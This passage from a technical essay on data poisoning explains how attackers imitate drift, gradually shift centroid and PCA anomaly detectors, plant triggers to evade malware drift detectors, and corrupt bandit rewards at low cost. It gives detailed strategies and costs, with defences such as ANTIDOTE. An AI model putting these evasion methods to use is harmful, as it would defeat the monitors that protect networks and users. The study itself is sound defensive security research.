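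A coordinated campaign of sincere clicks is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whom the site is meant to serve. Suppose a chess federation asks its members to visit the site and click on whatever they enjoy. Every click is sincere, but the visitors are no longer typical of the site's readership. If the site is meant to please whoever visits, this is ordinary drift and the site should adapt. If it is meant to serve its regular readers, it should give the federation's clicks less weight, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

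Bursztein describes a 2017 campaign in which a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. A rating from someone who has never opened the app is clearly in bad faith, but someone who used it and hated it could have left an identical one, so the rating alone doesn't reveal the motive.

### Two worlds with the same data

This problem isn't specific to ratings, and a better detector won't always solve it. In the earlier example of drift, the arrival of students at the start of term lowered A's click rate from 0.6 to 0.44 and raised B's from 0.4 to 0.56. An attacker can produce the same figures without a single new student. Suppose his accounts make up a share $s$ of all visits, always click on B and never click on A. The site then records click rates of

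$$0.6(1-s) \ \text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4(1-s)+s \ \text{ for B}.$$

With $s = 4/15$, or about 27% of visits, these are exactly 0.44 and 0.56.

If the site records only which headline it showed and whether the visitor clicked, and the attacker's visits are randomly mixed in with other visits, every possible sequence of data has the same probability in both worlds. Experimenting with the headlines won't distinguish the two worlds either, because each headline has the same click rate in both.

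To put this generally, let $P_A$ and $P_D$ be the probability distributions of the stream under attack and under genuine drift, and suppose the two are equally likely beforehand. A detector is a rule that reports an attack for some set $E$ of possible streams and drift for all the others. Its chance of being right is

$$\tfrac12 P_A(E) + \tfrac12\big(1-P_D(E)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_D),$$

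where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distributions are identical, the distance is zero and the detector does no better than a coin flip. If the attacker's imitation is imperfect and the distance is 0.1, the detector can be right at most 55% of the time. When attacks are rare, a detector that always reports drift will usually be right, but it will never catch an attack.

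The site loses clicks because it can't tell drift from an attack. Under drift it should show B, and showing A loses 0.12 clicks per reader. Under attack it should show A, and showing B loses 0.2 clicks per genuine reader. To limit its worst-case loss, the site can show B to a random 37.5% of visitors, which loses 0.075 clicks per genuine reader under either drift or attack. No rule that relies on the stream alone can guarantee a smaller loss.

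In control engineering, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved a similar result for power grids and water networks in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They model these systems with linear equations and show that an attack is undetectable exactly when the system could have produced the same measurements without an attack, starting from some normal state. In one of their examples, an attacker steals water from a reservoir undetected. Injecting secret test signals into the system doesn't rule out such attacks. These worst-case results assume an attacker who knows everything about the system, and most attackers know far less.

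Pasqualetti and colleagues also find that a monitor that relates measurements over time is much harder to fool than one that checks each moment separately. Similarly, if the news site keeps a history for each account, the attacker's accounts soon stand out, because a real student would click on B ten times out of ten with a probability of only 0.6%. To stay hidden, his accounts must click on A 40% of the time and on B 60% of the time, as students do. He can still produce data identical to those from the start of term, but he then needs 80% of all visits instead of 27%, or four fake visits for every genuine one.

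### What can break the tie

To tell the two cases apart, the site needs information that the attacker can't imitate. One option is to check where the data come from. Confirming that the new readers were enrolled at a university would settle the question, but most sites have only weaker evidence, such as an account's age or internet address. In Bursztein's article, Google advises capping the number of training examples that each user can contribute, or giving a user's later reports less and less weight. This forces the attacker to spread his reports over many accounts, though it doesn't identify him. He can buy accounts and addresses on a busy black market, which the widespread use of such limits has helped create. Looking at who benefits can also mislead. Bursztein has seen attackers promote other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks, or to get innocent users punished.

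A small amount of trusted data can be enough to learn from a poisoned dataset. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider a dataset in which half the points are fake and differ from the real ones only by a large shift, so nothing in the data indicates which half is real. They show that in many problems of this kind a learner can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is approximately right. It then needs only about $\log m$ verified points to choose among $m$ candidates. The chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists.

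The news site has two candidates for A's true click rate, 0.6 and 0.44. If it shows A to 100 readers it knows are genuine and picks the candidate closer to their click rate, it will choose correctly about 95% of the time. Without readers it knows are genuine, even a million more ordinary clicks wouldn't help it choose.

The trusted readers must come from the current readership, though, because a hundred readers from before term would favor A in both worlds. The same problem affects what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must get right before release. Such a dataset works fairly well for a spam filter, since last year's lottery scam is still spam, but a golden dataset of last year's clicks could stop a recommender from adapting to a real change in taste.

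Trusted labels may also arrive too late to catch the poisoning. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection systems, points out that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone discovers it. By then the evidence of a problem is hidden in the labels the developer would normally use to check the model.

Knowing how fast real drift can go also helps. If students take a week to return to campus, a complete change in the readership within an hour must have another cause. Bursztein advises developers to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one, for example on the same traffic, which can reveal sudden changes. A limit on the speed of honest drift even makes it possible to guarantee a low error rate. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) recounts a theorem that a learner can keep its error rate near $\epsilon$ if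 the correct rule changes by no more than about $\epsilon^2/d$ per round, where $d$ measures how complicated the possible rules are. Halving the error therefore requires drift to be four times slower. But a speed limit can't expose an attacker who stays within it, such as one who spreads his fake students over a week.

Similarly, *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) proves that reliable information about a control system's starting state can expose attacks that would otherwise be undetectable.

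### Experiments with poisoning and drift detectors

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) made the first substantial attempt to separate poisoning from drift in data streams, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They distinguish attacks that insert individual bad examples from attacks that insert a false "concept", a block of examples that agree with one another and so don't look like outliers. Both can interfere with a model's adaptation to real drift, and a false concept can also trigger adaptation when nothing has changed.

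Korycki and Krawczyk tested both attacks on 12 streams, six artificial and six real, each with between one and ten million examples. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In the other they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. The model was a decision tree that updates as data arrive, and a drift detector decided when to replace it. With five standard detectors, the tree's accuracy was often close to random guessing at the higher rates of label flipping, and worse than random guessing when there were many false concepts. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent data, while limiting the influence of examples that look extreme or noisy. It signals drift when the trend in the network's errors on one batch of data no longer helps predict the trend on the next. It ranked first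 on all 12 streams in both experiments.

This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because neither attack imitated a plausible drift. Random label flips are closer to noise than to a deliberate attack, and the false concepts didn't have to resemble anything the stream might become. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect poisoned data to be a small share of the stream and often to come in bursts, while real drift becomes increasingly common. If they are right, those differences would distinguish poisoning from drift, but an attacker who steadily supplies 27% of the visits doesn't fit their description.

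More recent evidence also suggests that developers shouldn't treat a drift alarm as a poisoning alarm. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of internet-connected devices, checked whether alarms from one of the same standard detectors coincided with poisoned samples. None did when the attacker flipped labels, and 1 of 24 did in one trial where the attacker added noise to the inputs instead. Requiring them to coincide exactly is a strict test, however, because the detector responds to a run of errors and its alarm may come some time after the sample that caused them.

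Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, gave the attacker a more realistic task. Their victim uses one model to classify files as malicious or benign and a drift detector to rank files by how unusual they are. A human analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection, which is 8% of the files in Bodmas and 12% in Androzoo, the two datasets used. To succeed, a malicious file must be classified as benign and stay out of the analyst's 500.

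The attacker knows a tenth of the original training files. He uses them to train substitute models and to find a trigger, a set of changes that makes files look benign without breaking them. He adds the trigger to harmless files and uploads them to a platform from which the victim collects training data. These files are correctly labeled "benign". After the victim retrains, the attacker adds the same trigger to malware.

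When the attack targeted only the classifier, adding 100 poisoned files to a Bodmas training set of more than 22,000 let between 87% and 100% of the malware pass as benign, depending on the attacker's substitute model. These figures are averages over 30 runs. When the attack targeted both the classifier and the drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made it less successful.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how CADE, one of the detectors, works. It compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far the file lies from the center of the benign ones. It must also be able to reconstruct the files from these numbers, so it has to keep different files apart. When many poisoned files crowd around the center, CADE learns to place files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. In one test on Androzoo, the average distance of files with the trigger from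 the center rose from 1.72 to 2.35 as the number of poisoned files increased from 500 to 4,000. But with the same model designs on Bodmas, it fell from 0.229 to 0.148 between 100 and 1,000 poisoned files, so neither attackers nor defenders can count on crowding to occur.

The study also tested evasion without any poisoning. On the Bodmas dataset, allowing larger changes to the malware raised the attacker's success against the classifier alone from 78% to 100%. But large changes also made the malware unlike anything in the training data, which helped CADE flag it. The other detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between benign and malicious. A heavily altered file can be far from every ordinary benign file and still lie well on the benign side of that boundary, so CADE can flag a file that Transcendent accepts.

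The attacker in these experiments tuned his changes against one substitute model at a time, either a classifier or a detector. An attacker who tuned them against both at once might do considerably better.

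## How gradual poisoning moves a model that keeps retraining

The attackers in Yang and colleagues' malware experiments planted their files, waited for one retraining and then attacked. A model that retrains repeatedly also allows a slower attack. The attacker sends data that the current model only just accepts, and the model shifts slightly towards that data when it retrains. It then accepts data it would have rejected before, so the attacker can send slightly more extreme data next time.

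### A detector that follows its own average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how fast gradual poisoning can move one simple kind of detector. The detector turns each request to a web server into a list of numbers, treats that list as a point in space, and keeps a running mean of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance $r$ of the mean and flags anything further away as a possible attack.

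The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside this radius. He can't edit the stored data, but he can send requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that he always knows where the mean is. This is plausible because anyone who can listen to the same traffic can compute nearly the same mean.

The attacker does best to place each point exactly $r$ from the current mean, in the direction of his target, because a nearer point would move the mean less and the detector would discard a farther one. Each accepted point moves the boundary, so he can place the next one slightly closer to the target.

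Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points and never forgets anything. The attacker's $k$-th point is then one of $n+k$, so it moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ attack points the total shift is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{r}{n+k} \;\le\; r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),$$

and for large $n$ the two sides are almost equal. A shift of $D$ radii therefore takes about $n(e^{D}-1)$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of $3r$, enough to bring in a target that started $4r$ from the mean, takes about 19,000 points. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential growth in 2006, and it looked like good news for defenders.

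But a detector that never forgets also responds less and less to honest change. To keep up with drift, it can give every new point a fixed weight of $1/n$ and shrink the weight of everything older by a factor of $1-1/n$. Each attack point then moves the mean by $r/n$, however many came before it, and the total shift is

$$r\,\frac{i}{n}.$$

The same shift of $3r$ now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,000.

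Another common way to forget is to keep only the last $n$ points. This sliding window is worse for the defender than fixed-rate forgetting, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as similar. The points dropped in the first $n$ rounds are honest ones from around the original mean. As the mean moves away from them, replacing an honest point with a hostile one shifts the mean further each time. If the dropped points average out to the original mean, the shift after $i \le n$ attack points is about $r(e^{i/n}-1)$. After 1,000 points that is $1.7r$, compared with $r$ under fixed-rate forgetting.

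With $n = 1{,}000$ and an attacker who supplies every new point, he needs roughly the following numbers of points:

| Shift of the mean | Detector keeps everything | Fixed-rate forgetting | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18r$ | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| $r$ | 1,700 | 1,000 | 690 |
| $3r$ | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |

As with the recommender's click averages, the forgetting that lets a detector track drift also helps the attacker. The operator can slow the attack by choosing a larger $n$, but the detector then also adapts more slowly to legitimate change. Forgetting makes little difference for a target just outside the boundary, where the attacker needs 180 points and would need only 200 if the detector forgot nothing.

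Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. When the data had many dimensions, the mean moved faster than under fixed-rate forgetting.

The recommender's estimate of a click rate is also a running average, but it always stays between 0 and 1 because each click counts as 1 and each non-click as 0. The detector's limit on acceptable data moves with its mean, so an attacker who supplies all the data can move the mean as far as he likes.

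### Honest data pull the mean back

In practice, honest users keep sending requests during the attack. Suppose a fraction $v$ of the points is hostile and the honest points still center on the original mean. Write $D$ for the current shift, now measured as a distance. Under fixed-rate forgetting, a hostile point moves the mean forward by $r/n$, and an honest one pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per point is

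$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\,v\,r-(1-v)\,D\,\big],$$

which is zero when $D = r\,v/(1-v)$. At this distance the two forces balance and the attack stalls. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can shift the mean by an average of about $0.11r$, and one with half the traffic by $r$, no matter how long they keep going.

Kloft and Laskov give the expected shift after $i$ points, honest and hostile together, as

$$r\,\frac{v}{1-v}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

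With $n = 1{,}000$ and 10% hostile points, the mean moves 95% of the way to its ceiling after about 3,300 points, about 330 of them from the attacker.

The ceiling doesn't depend on $n$. It doesn't depend on forgetting either, because a detector with a perfect memory has the same balance of forces and only takes smaller and smaller steps. It would need about 27,000 points to get equally close. Forgetting therefore determines how fast the attacker moves the mean, but his share of the traffic determines how far. A shift of $3r$ would take more than 75% of all traffic with either kind of memory. (Kloft and Laskov's paper prints the condition for failure with the inequality reversed. An attack fails if its target lies further outside the boundary than the ceiling, not nearer.)

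This reasoning assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the mean moves, the honest points farthest from it start to fall outside the radius, and the detector discards them. This weakens the pull back towards the original mean. If the honest points all lie within $r$ of the original mean, a shift of more than $2r$ excludes every one of them, and the detector learns only from the attacker.

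Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest points, it returns to an earlier safe state. For honest data spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, they prove that the expected shift then stays below

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 10% hostile traffic and a limit of 0.5% on false alarms, the ceiling rises only from $0.111r$ to $0.117r$. But to enforce that limit, the operator has to know which rejected points were honest. Real drift also causes false alarms, so a detector that undoes its updates whenever false alarms rise may stop adapting when its users have changed.

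To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and generated attacks with 20 real exploits from a standard security-testing toolkit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The formula predicts that an attacker would need 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the most distant. Simulated attacks closely matched these predictions. With the nearest exploit, the attack failed at 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded at 6%. With the most distant, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

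This protects a busy server more than a quiet one. If honest users send 10,000 requests a day, an attacker needs to send about 600 a day for 5.5% of the traffic and about 1,800 for 15%. One computer can easily send that many. At 100 million honest requests a day, the attacker needs between 6 and 18 million, which is expensive and hard to hide.

### Boiling frogs on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, attacked a more complicated detector that monitored a whole network. They used traffic records from Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites across the United States. The attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic along one route without being detected.

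The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. On Abilene, four patterns captured most of the variation in traffic across all the links. The detector treated these patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic did not fit them. Each week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged.

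PCA models the main variation in its training data, so during the training week the attacker sent bursts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the route he meant to flood. The detector then learned to treat large swings on this route as normal, and his later flood fitted that pattern.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first knew nothing about the traffic and sent chaff at random times. The second could see the current traffic on the link where he entered the network, and added chaff when it was already heavier than average. The third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. The researchers included this unrealistic attacker to find the limits of the method.

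Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% of floods from the attacker who could see one link and 38% from the all-knowing attacker. An attacker whose flood fails can try again a few minutes later, so the chance of eventually evading detection is higher than 28%. When the attacker who saw one link used chaff to raise average traffic by 20%, the detector was little better than guessing at telling floods from normal traffic.

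A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also designed a slower attack, called Boiling Frog after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water gradually heating. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector excludes the traffic it flags from its training data, but the chaff it misses enters the next week's training data and makes the larger dose that follows look more normal.

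When the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff when traffic grew by 5% a week or less. At 15%, it discarded much more at first, but after a month, training on the chaff it kept had lowered its rejection rate to the same level.

To reach a 50% success rate in a single week, the attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18%. The abstract of a companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, describes the slow attack as using much less chaff. This is clearly true of the first week, but if increases of 5% a week compound, traffic in the third week is 16% above normal, close to the 18% needed in a single week. The slow attack's main advantage may be that no week looks very different from the one before.

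The single-week results came from real Abilene traffic, but the multi-week results came from artificial traffic. The real traffic changed so much over the six months of records that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore generated traffic with the same daily and weekly cycles but no long-term drift. They argue that this makes their result stronger, because the detector failed in conditions that should have suited it. The result shows that the detector can be poisoned when traffic is stable, but leaves open how well an attacker could plan several weeks of poisoning on a network whose ordinary traffic keeps changing.

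### Replacing the variance with a median

The defense that gives *ANTIDOTE* its name keeps the weekly retraining but changes how the detector measures variation. Variance depends on the square of each reading's distance from the mean, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). For readings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\big|\,x_i-\operatorname{median}_j(x_j)\,\big|,$$

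multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable with the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1 before scaling. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, but the median is still 10 and the MAD is still 1. The attacker would have to control about half of the readings to move the MAD without limit.

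ANTIDOTE searches for the patterns along which the MAD is largest and treats those as normal. It sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does. The new threshold was necessary because the original was designed for normally distributed errors and would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic when used with the new patterns.

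On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the PCA detector. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that 10% chaff from the attacker who could see one link badly degraded the PCA detector's ability to separate floods from normal traffic, but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE's. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly all routes through the network.

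The defense is particularly effective against this attack because chaff works by creating extreme values. It is less effective against an attacker who can supply many moderate readings. If 20% of the readings are hostile and all lie above the honest ones, the overall median falls at the 62.5th percentile of the honest readings. This error is limited, but it may be enough for the attack to succeed if its target is close to the boundary.

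### Detectors that were harder to boil

Later work on industrial plants produced a more encouraging result. Kravchik and Shabtai tested autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. Such a detector is trained on a plant's normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reconstructs the current readings badly. Operators keep retraining it as those normal readings drift.

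*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested two ways of generating poisoned readings. One interpolated between normal readings and those of the planned attack, so that the detector would come to accept the attack in small steps. The other used the gradient of the training process to calculate which changes to the data would do most to hide the attack. Both could succeed, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks that the paper considered relevant.

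The difference from the centroid detector is plausible. The centroid detector learns only a running mean, and every accepted point moves that mean predictably. An autoencoder has to reconstruct many related signals at once, and it keeps training on normal readings that counteract the poisoned ones. A small change in the data may not produce a small change in what the detector accepts.

Later that year, however, Kravchik and Shabtai, now with Battista Biggio, reported successful attacks with the same two methods on both artificial and real plant data, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). The earlier resistance was therefore not a general property of autoencoders. The two papers suggest that such a detector can be poisoned, but that success depends heavily on which attack the poisoner wants to hide. None of this work proves a limit like the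 one for the centroid detector, so an operator can't infer from failed attacks that the next one will fail.

### Attacks on models that learn from labels

The detectors discussed so far learned what normal data look like. A classifier such as a spam filter instead learns from labeled examples, and an attacker can choose which ones to alter. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied linear classifiers that update by gradient descent, in which each new example moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

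The attacker's goal depends on when the model is used. In the semi-online setting, a developer trains on a stream of data but uses only the final model, so the attacker cares only about that model. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, and the attacker wants to maximize the total damage over all rounds.

The order of the data matters in both settings. A running estimate that updates by $w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t(x_t - w_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, makes this easy to see. The weight of example $t$ in the final estimate after $T$ rounds is

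$$\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s).$$

If $\eta_t = 1/t$, every example has weight $1/T$, and the estimate is the ordinary average. With a constant rate, recent examples count most, so an attacker who cares only about the final model should wait until the end. If the rate shrinks faster than $1/t$, early examples count most. With $\eta_t = 1/t^2$, the first example always keeps at least half of the total weight.

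For a classifier, the effect of one altered example passes through every later update, and Wang and Chaudhuri compute it with the chain rule from calculus. The attacker may alter at most $K$ examples, and every altered example must stay within a fixed range, so he can't win with one enormous value. Trying every possible set of $K$ positions would take far too long, so they propose three shortcuts:

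- The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest effect.
- The interval attack looks for the best unbroken run of $K$ examples.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block of examples at the start, then others at regular intervals to stop the model from recovering.

The last of these suits the fully online setting, where a burst of poisoned data does most of its damage to the models produced soon after it.

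In experiments on four datasets, attackers who considered the order of the data did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. The semi-online setting was more vulnerable than the fully online one, and learners were more vulnerable when their learning rate decayed rapidly.

The finding about learning rates differs from the centroid analysis, in which shrinking steps made a detector harder to move, because the two attackers start at different times. Kloft and Laskov's detector has already learned from $n$ honest points when the attack begins. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the first examples, when the steps are largest, and the later honest examples then have too little weight to repair the damage. A decaying learning rate protects whatever the model learned early, so a developer who relies on it needs to be sure that the early data were clean.

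Wang and Chaudhuri also assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings, any defenses and the entire stream of data, including examples that haven't arrived yet. This is reasonable if the attacker has a copy of a dataset that a developer will later feed to the model in a known order, but not for a spam filter, since nobody knows what email will arrive tomorrow.

### Poisoning as a control problem

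Zhang, Zhu and Lessard dropped the assumption that the attacker can see the future. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), they treat poisoning as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer a rocket with as little fuel as possible. The model's weights $w_t$ correspond to the rocket's position, and the altered data to the thrust. When a genuine example $z_t$ arrives, the attacker replaces it with $\tilde z_t$, and the model updates by its usual rule $f$. In simplified form, he solves

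$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\Big[g(w_t)+\lambda\,d(z_t,\tilde z_t)\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_{t+1}=f(w_t,\tilde z_t).$$

Here $g$ is small when the model behaves as the attacker wants, $d$ measures how much he changed the example, and $\lambda$ sets how much he cares about keeping changes small. The expectation is over future examples, which he must predict from those he has already seen.

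One attack method uses guesses about future examples to plan several rounds ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again when the next real example arrives. Another uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy by trial and error. The attacker still needs to know the learner's update rule and current weights, and must be able to change examples before they reach the model.

This formulation explains why gradual attacks can be the best ones. Suppose the model doesn't forget, and the penalty for each change is the square of its size, because large changes are much easier to notice. One change of size 1 has a penalty of 1. Ten changes of size 0.1 move the model equally far, but each has a penalty of 0.01, for a total of 0.1. If the model does forget, the earliest changes have partly worn off by the end, so the attacker should concentrate more effort near the time when he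 needs the result.

An attacker doesn't always need to plan ahead. Kloft and Laskov point out that a greedy attacker, who makes the largest possible move at every step, also gets the best overall result against a running mean with full memory or fixed-rate forgetting. For the rule that discards the nearest stored point, they could calculate only the best single step and had to test the whole sequence by simulation.

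Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti took the control approach further in *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), where the attacker changes only the labels. They use a standard theoretical setup in which a fixed model, the teacher, supplies the correct labels and another model, the student, learns from them round by round. The attacker chooses a second teacher and shifts the labels towards the ones it would give. For simple linear students, they calculated where learning eventually settles and proved that accuracy drops suddenly once the strength of the attack passes a threshold.

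A smooth change in the weights can cause a sudden change in accuracy. Suppose the student classifies each input by the sign of a score, and the attacker wants to reverse every answer. If the attacker shifts the labels a fraction $a$ of the way towards their opposites, the student's weights settle at $(1-2a)$ times the correct ones. At $a = 0.4$ the scores are a fifth of their correct size, but every answer is still right because the signs haven't changed. At $a = 0.6$ the signs have flipped and every answer is wrong. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the attack until it had succeeded, but someone monitoring the size of the scores would see them shrink beforehand.

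They also tested more complex models on real data and found the same general behavior. Greedy attacks were extremely efficient, especially when the model updated on small batches. With small batches, the attacker can see how the last few labels moved the model and adjust almost immediately. He doesn't need to predict future data, so frequent updates reduce the advantage that better-informed attackers had in the earlier studies.

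## Why bandit feedback makes poisoning cheap

An attacker who wants to shift a running average has to outweigh the legitimate data. Against Kloft and Laskov's detector, he needs to control a fixed share of all traffic, so he must inject more data as traffic grows. Bandit feedback removes most of this obstacle, because the learner gets outcomes only for the actions it takes and collects little data on an action once it looks bad. If an attacker can make a good action look bad, few legitimate outcomes remain to correct the mistake.

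The news site would be much harder to fool with full-information feedback, because every round would add to its data on both headlines. In 10,000 rounds it would record about 6,000 clicks for A and 4,000 for B, and an attacker would have to change about 2,000 records to make B look as popular as A. In a million rounds, the attacker would have to change about 200,000. Under bandit feedback, a few hundred changes are enough in both cases.

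### How UCB1 decides what to try

The $\epsilon$-greedy recommender experiments at random. UCB1, an algorithm from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, experiments where it knows least. It tries every arm once. From then on it gives each arm $j$ the score

$$\bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

and picks the arm with the highest one. Here $\bar r_j$ is the arm's average recorded reward, $n_j$ is how often the learner has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). After 1,000 rounds, a headline with 950 showings gets a bonus of 0.12 and a headline with 50 showings gets 0.53. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries the arm and creeps up while it doesn't, so UCB1 never abandons an arm for good. LinUCB, the Yahoo news algorithm of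 Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to the features of readers and articles.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 wastes few rounds. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an arm's average reward is $\Delta$ below the best arm's. Over $T$ rounds, UCB1 picks the worse arm on average at most

$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

times. The first term is the number of trials after which twice the arm's bonus is no larger than the gap $\Delta$. Beyond that point UCB1 can pick the arm only if one of the recorded averages is unusually far from its true value, and the remaining terms, about 4.3 in total, cover those unlucky cases. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, a hundredfold increase from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the bound by only half.

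### Lowering every reward except the target's

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can exploit this efficiency. The attacker is a strong adversary because in each round he sees which arm the learner picked and what reward it earned, and he can change the reward before the learner records it. He wants the learner to pick one particular inferior arm, the target, almost all the time.

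The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone. When the learner picks any other arm, he lowers that reward just enough to keep the arm's recorded average below the target's, with a safety margin for error in his estimates. He doesn't need to know the true averages, because he can estimate them from the rewards he sees.

Raising the target's rewards would take far more tampering. If the attack works, the learner picks the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to keep inflating its rewards throughout. On the news site, he would need to invent about 2,000 clicks on B in 10,000 rounds to lift its rate from 0.4 to 0.6. To lower A's rewards, he needs to tamper only when the site shows A, and each reduction makes the site less likely to show A again.

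Jun and colleagues measure the cost by adding up the sizes of all the changes. Against UCB, they prove that with high probability the attacker can make the learner pick the target in all but about $K\log T$ rounds, at a total cost that grows no faster than

$$\Big(\sum_i G_i + \sigma K\Big)\log T,$$

up to much smaller factors. Here $G_i$ is how far arm $i$'s true average lies above the target's (or zero if it lies below), and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Against $\epsilon$-greedy, the cost also grows with $\log T$ if the learner lets its rate of random trials fall in proportion to $1/t$, which is the usual advice.

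In one of their simulations, UCB chose between two arms for 10 million rounds. It picked the inferior arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack. Over 10,000 rounds, an $\epsilon$-greedy learner picked the inferior arm 6 times without an attack and 9,994 times under attack.

Those figures somewhat overstate what an attacker can do, because Jun and colleagues let him lower a reward by any amount. A single very large loss can keep UCB from choosing an arm for a very long time. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, used this to reduce the total change to the rewards to roughly $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Against $\epsilon$-greedy, the attacker can't get the total below $\log T$, because he can't influence the learner's random trials and has to corrupt the reward from each one. On a news site, he can't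 record anything worse than "no click", so he has to keep altering the feedback.

### The attack on two headlines

Suppose the site uses UCB1 and the attacker erases every click on A. The log then shows a click rate of 0 for A and 0.4 for the other headline. UCB1's guarantee applies to the recorded rewards, so it limits how often the site shows A. With a recorded gap of 0.4, the limit over 10,000 rounds is $8\ln(10{,}000)/0.4^2 + 4.3 \approx 465$ showings. Readers click on 60% of those, so the attacker erases at most about 280 clicks.

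| Average over many runs | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Showings of A, at most | 465 | 695 |
| Clicks the attacker erases, at most | 279 | 417 |
| Clicks the site loses, at least | about 1,900 | about 199,900 |
| Changes needed under full information | about 2,000 | about 200,000 |

Over 10,000 rounds, each erased click costs the site about seven genuine ones. Over a million rounds, each costs it about 480.

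The bound also overstates how many clicks the attacker would erase. UCB1 switches headlines when their scores cross, and solving for the crossing point gives about 94 showings of A in 10,000 rounds and 168 in a million. The attacker would then erase only about 56 clicks in the first case and 100 in the second.

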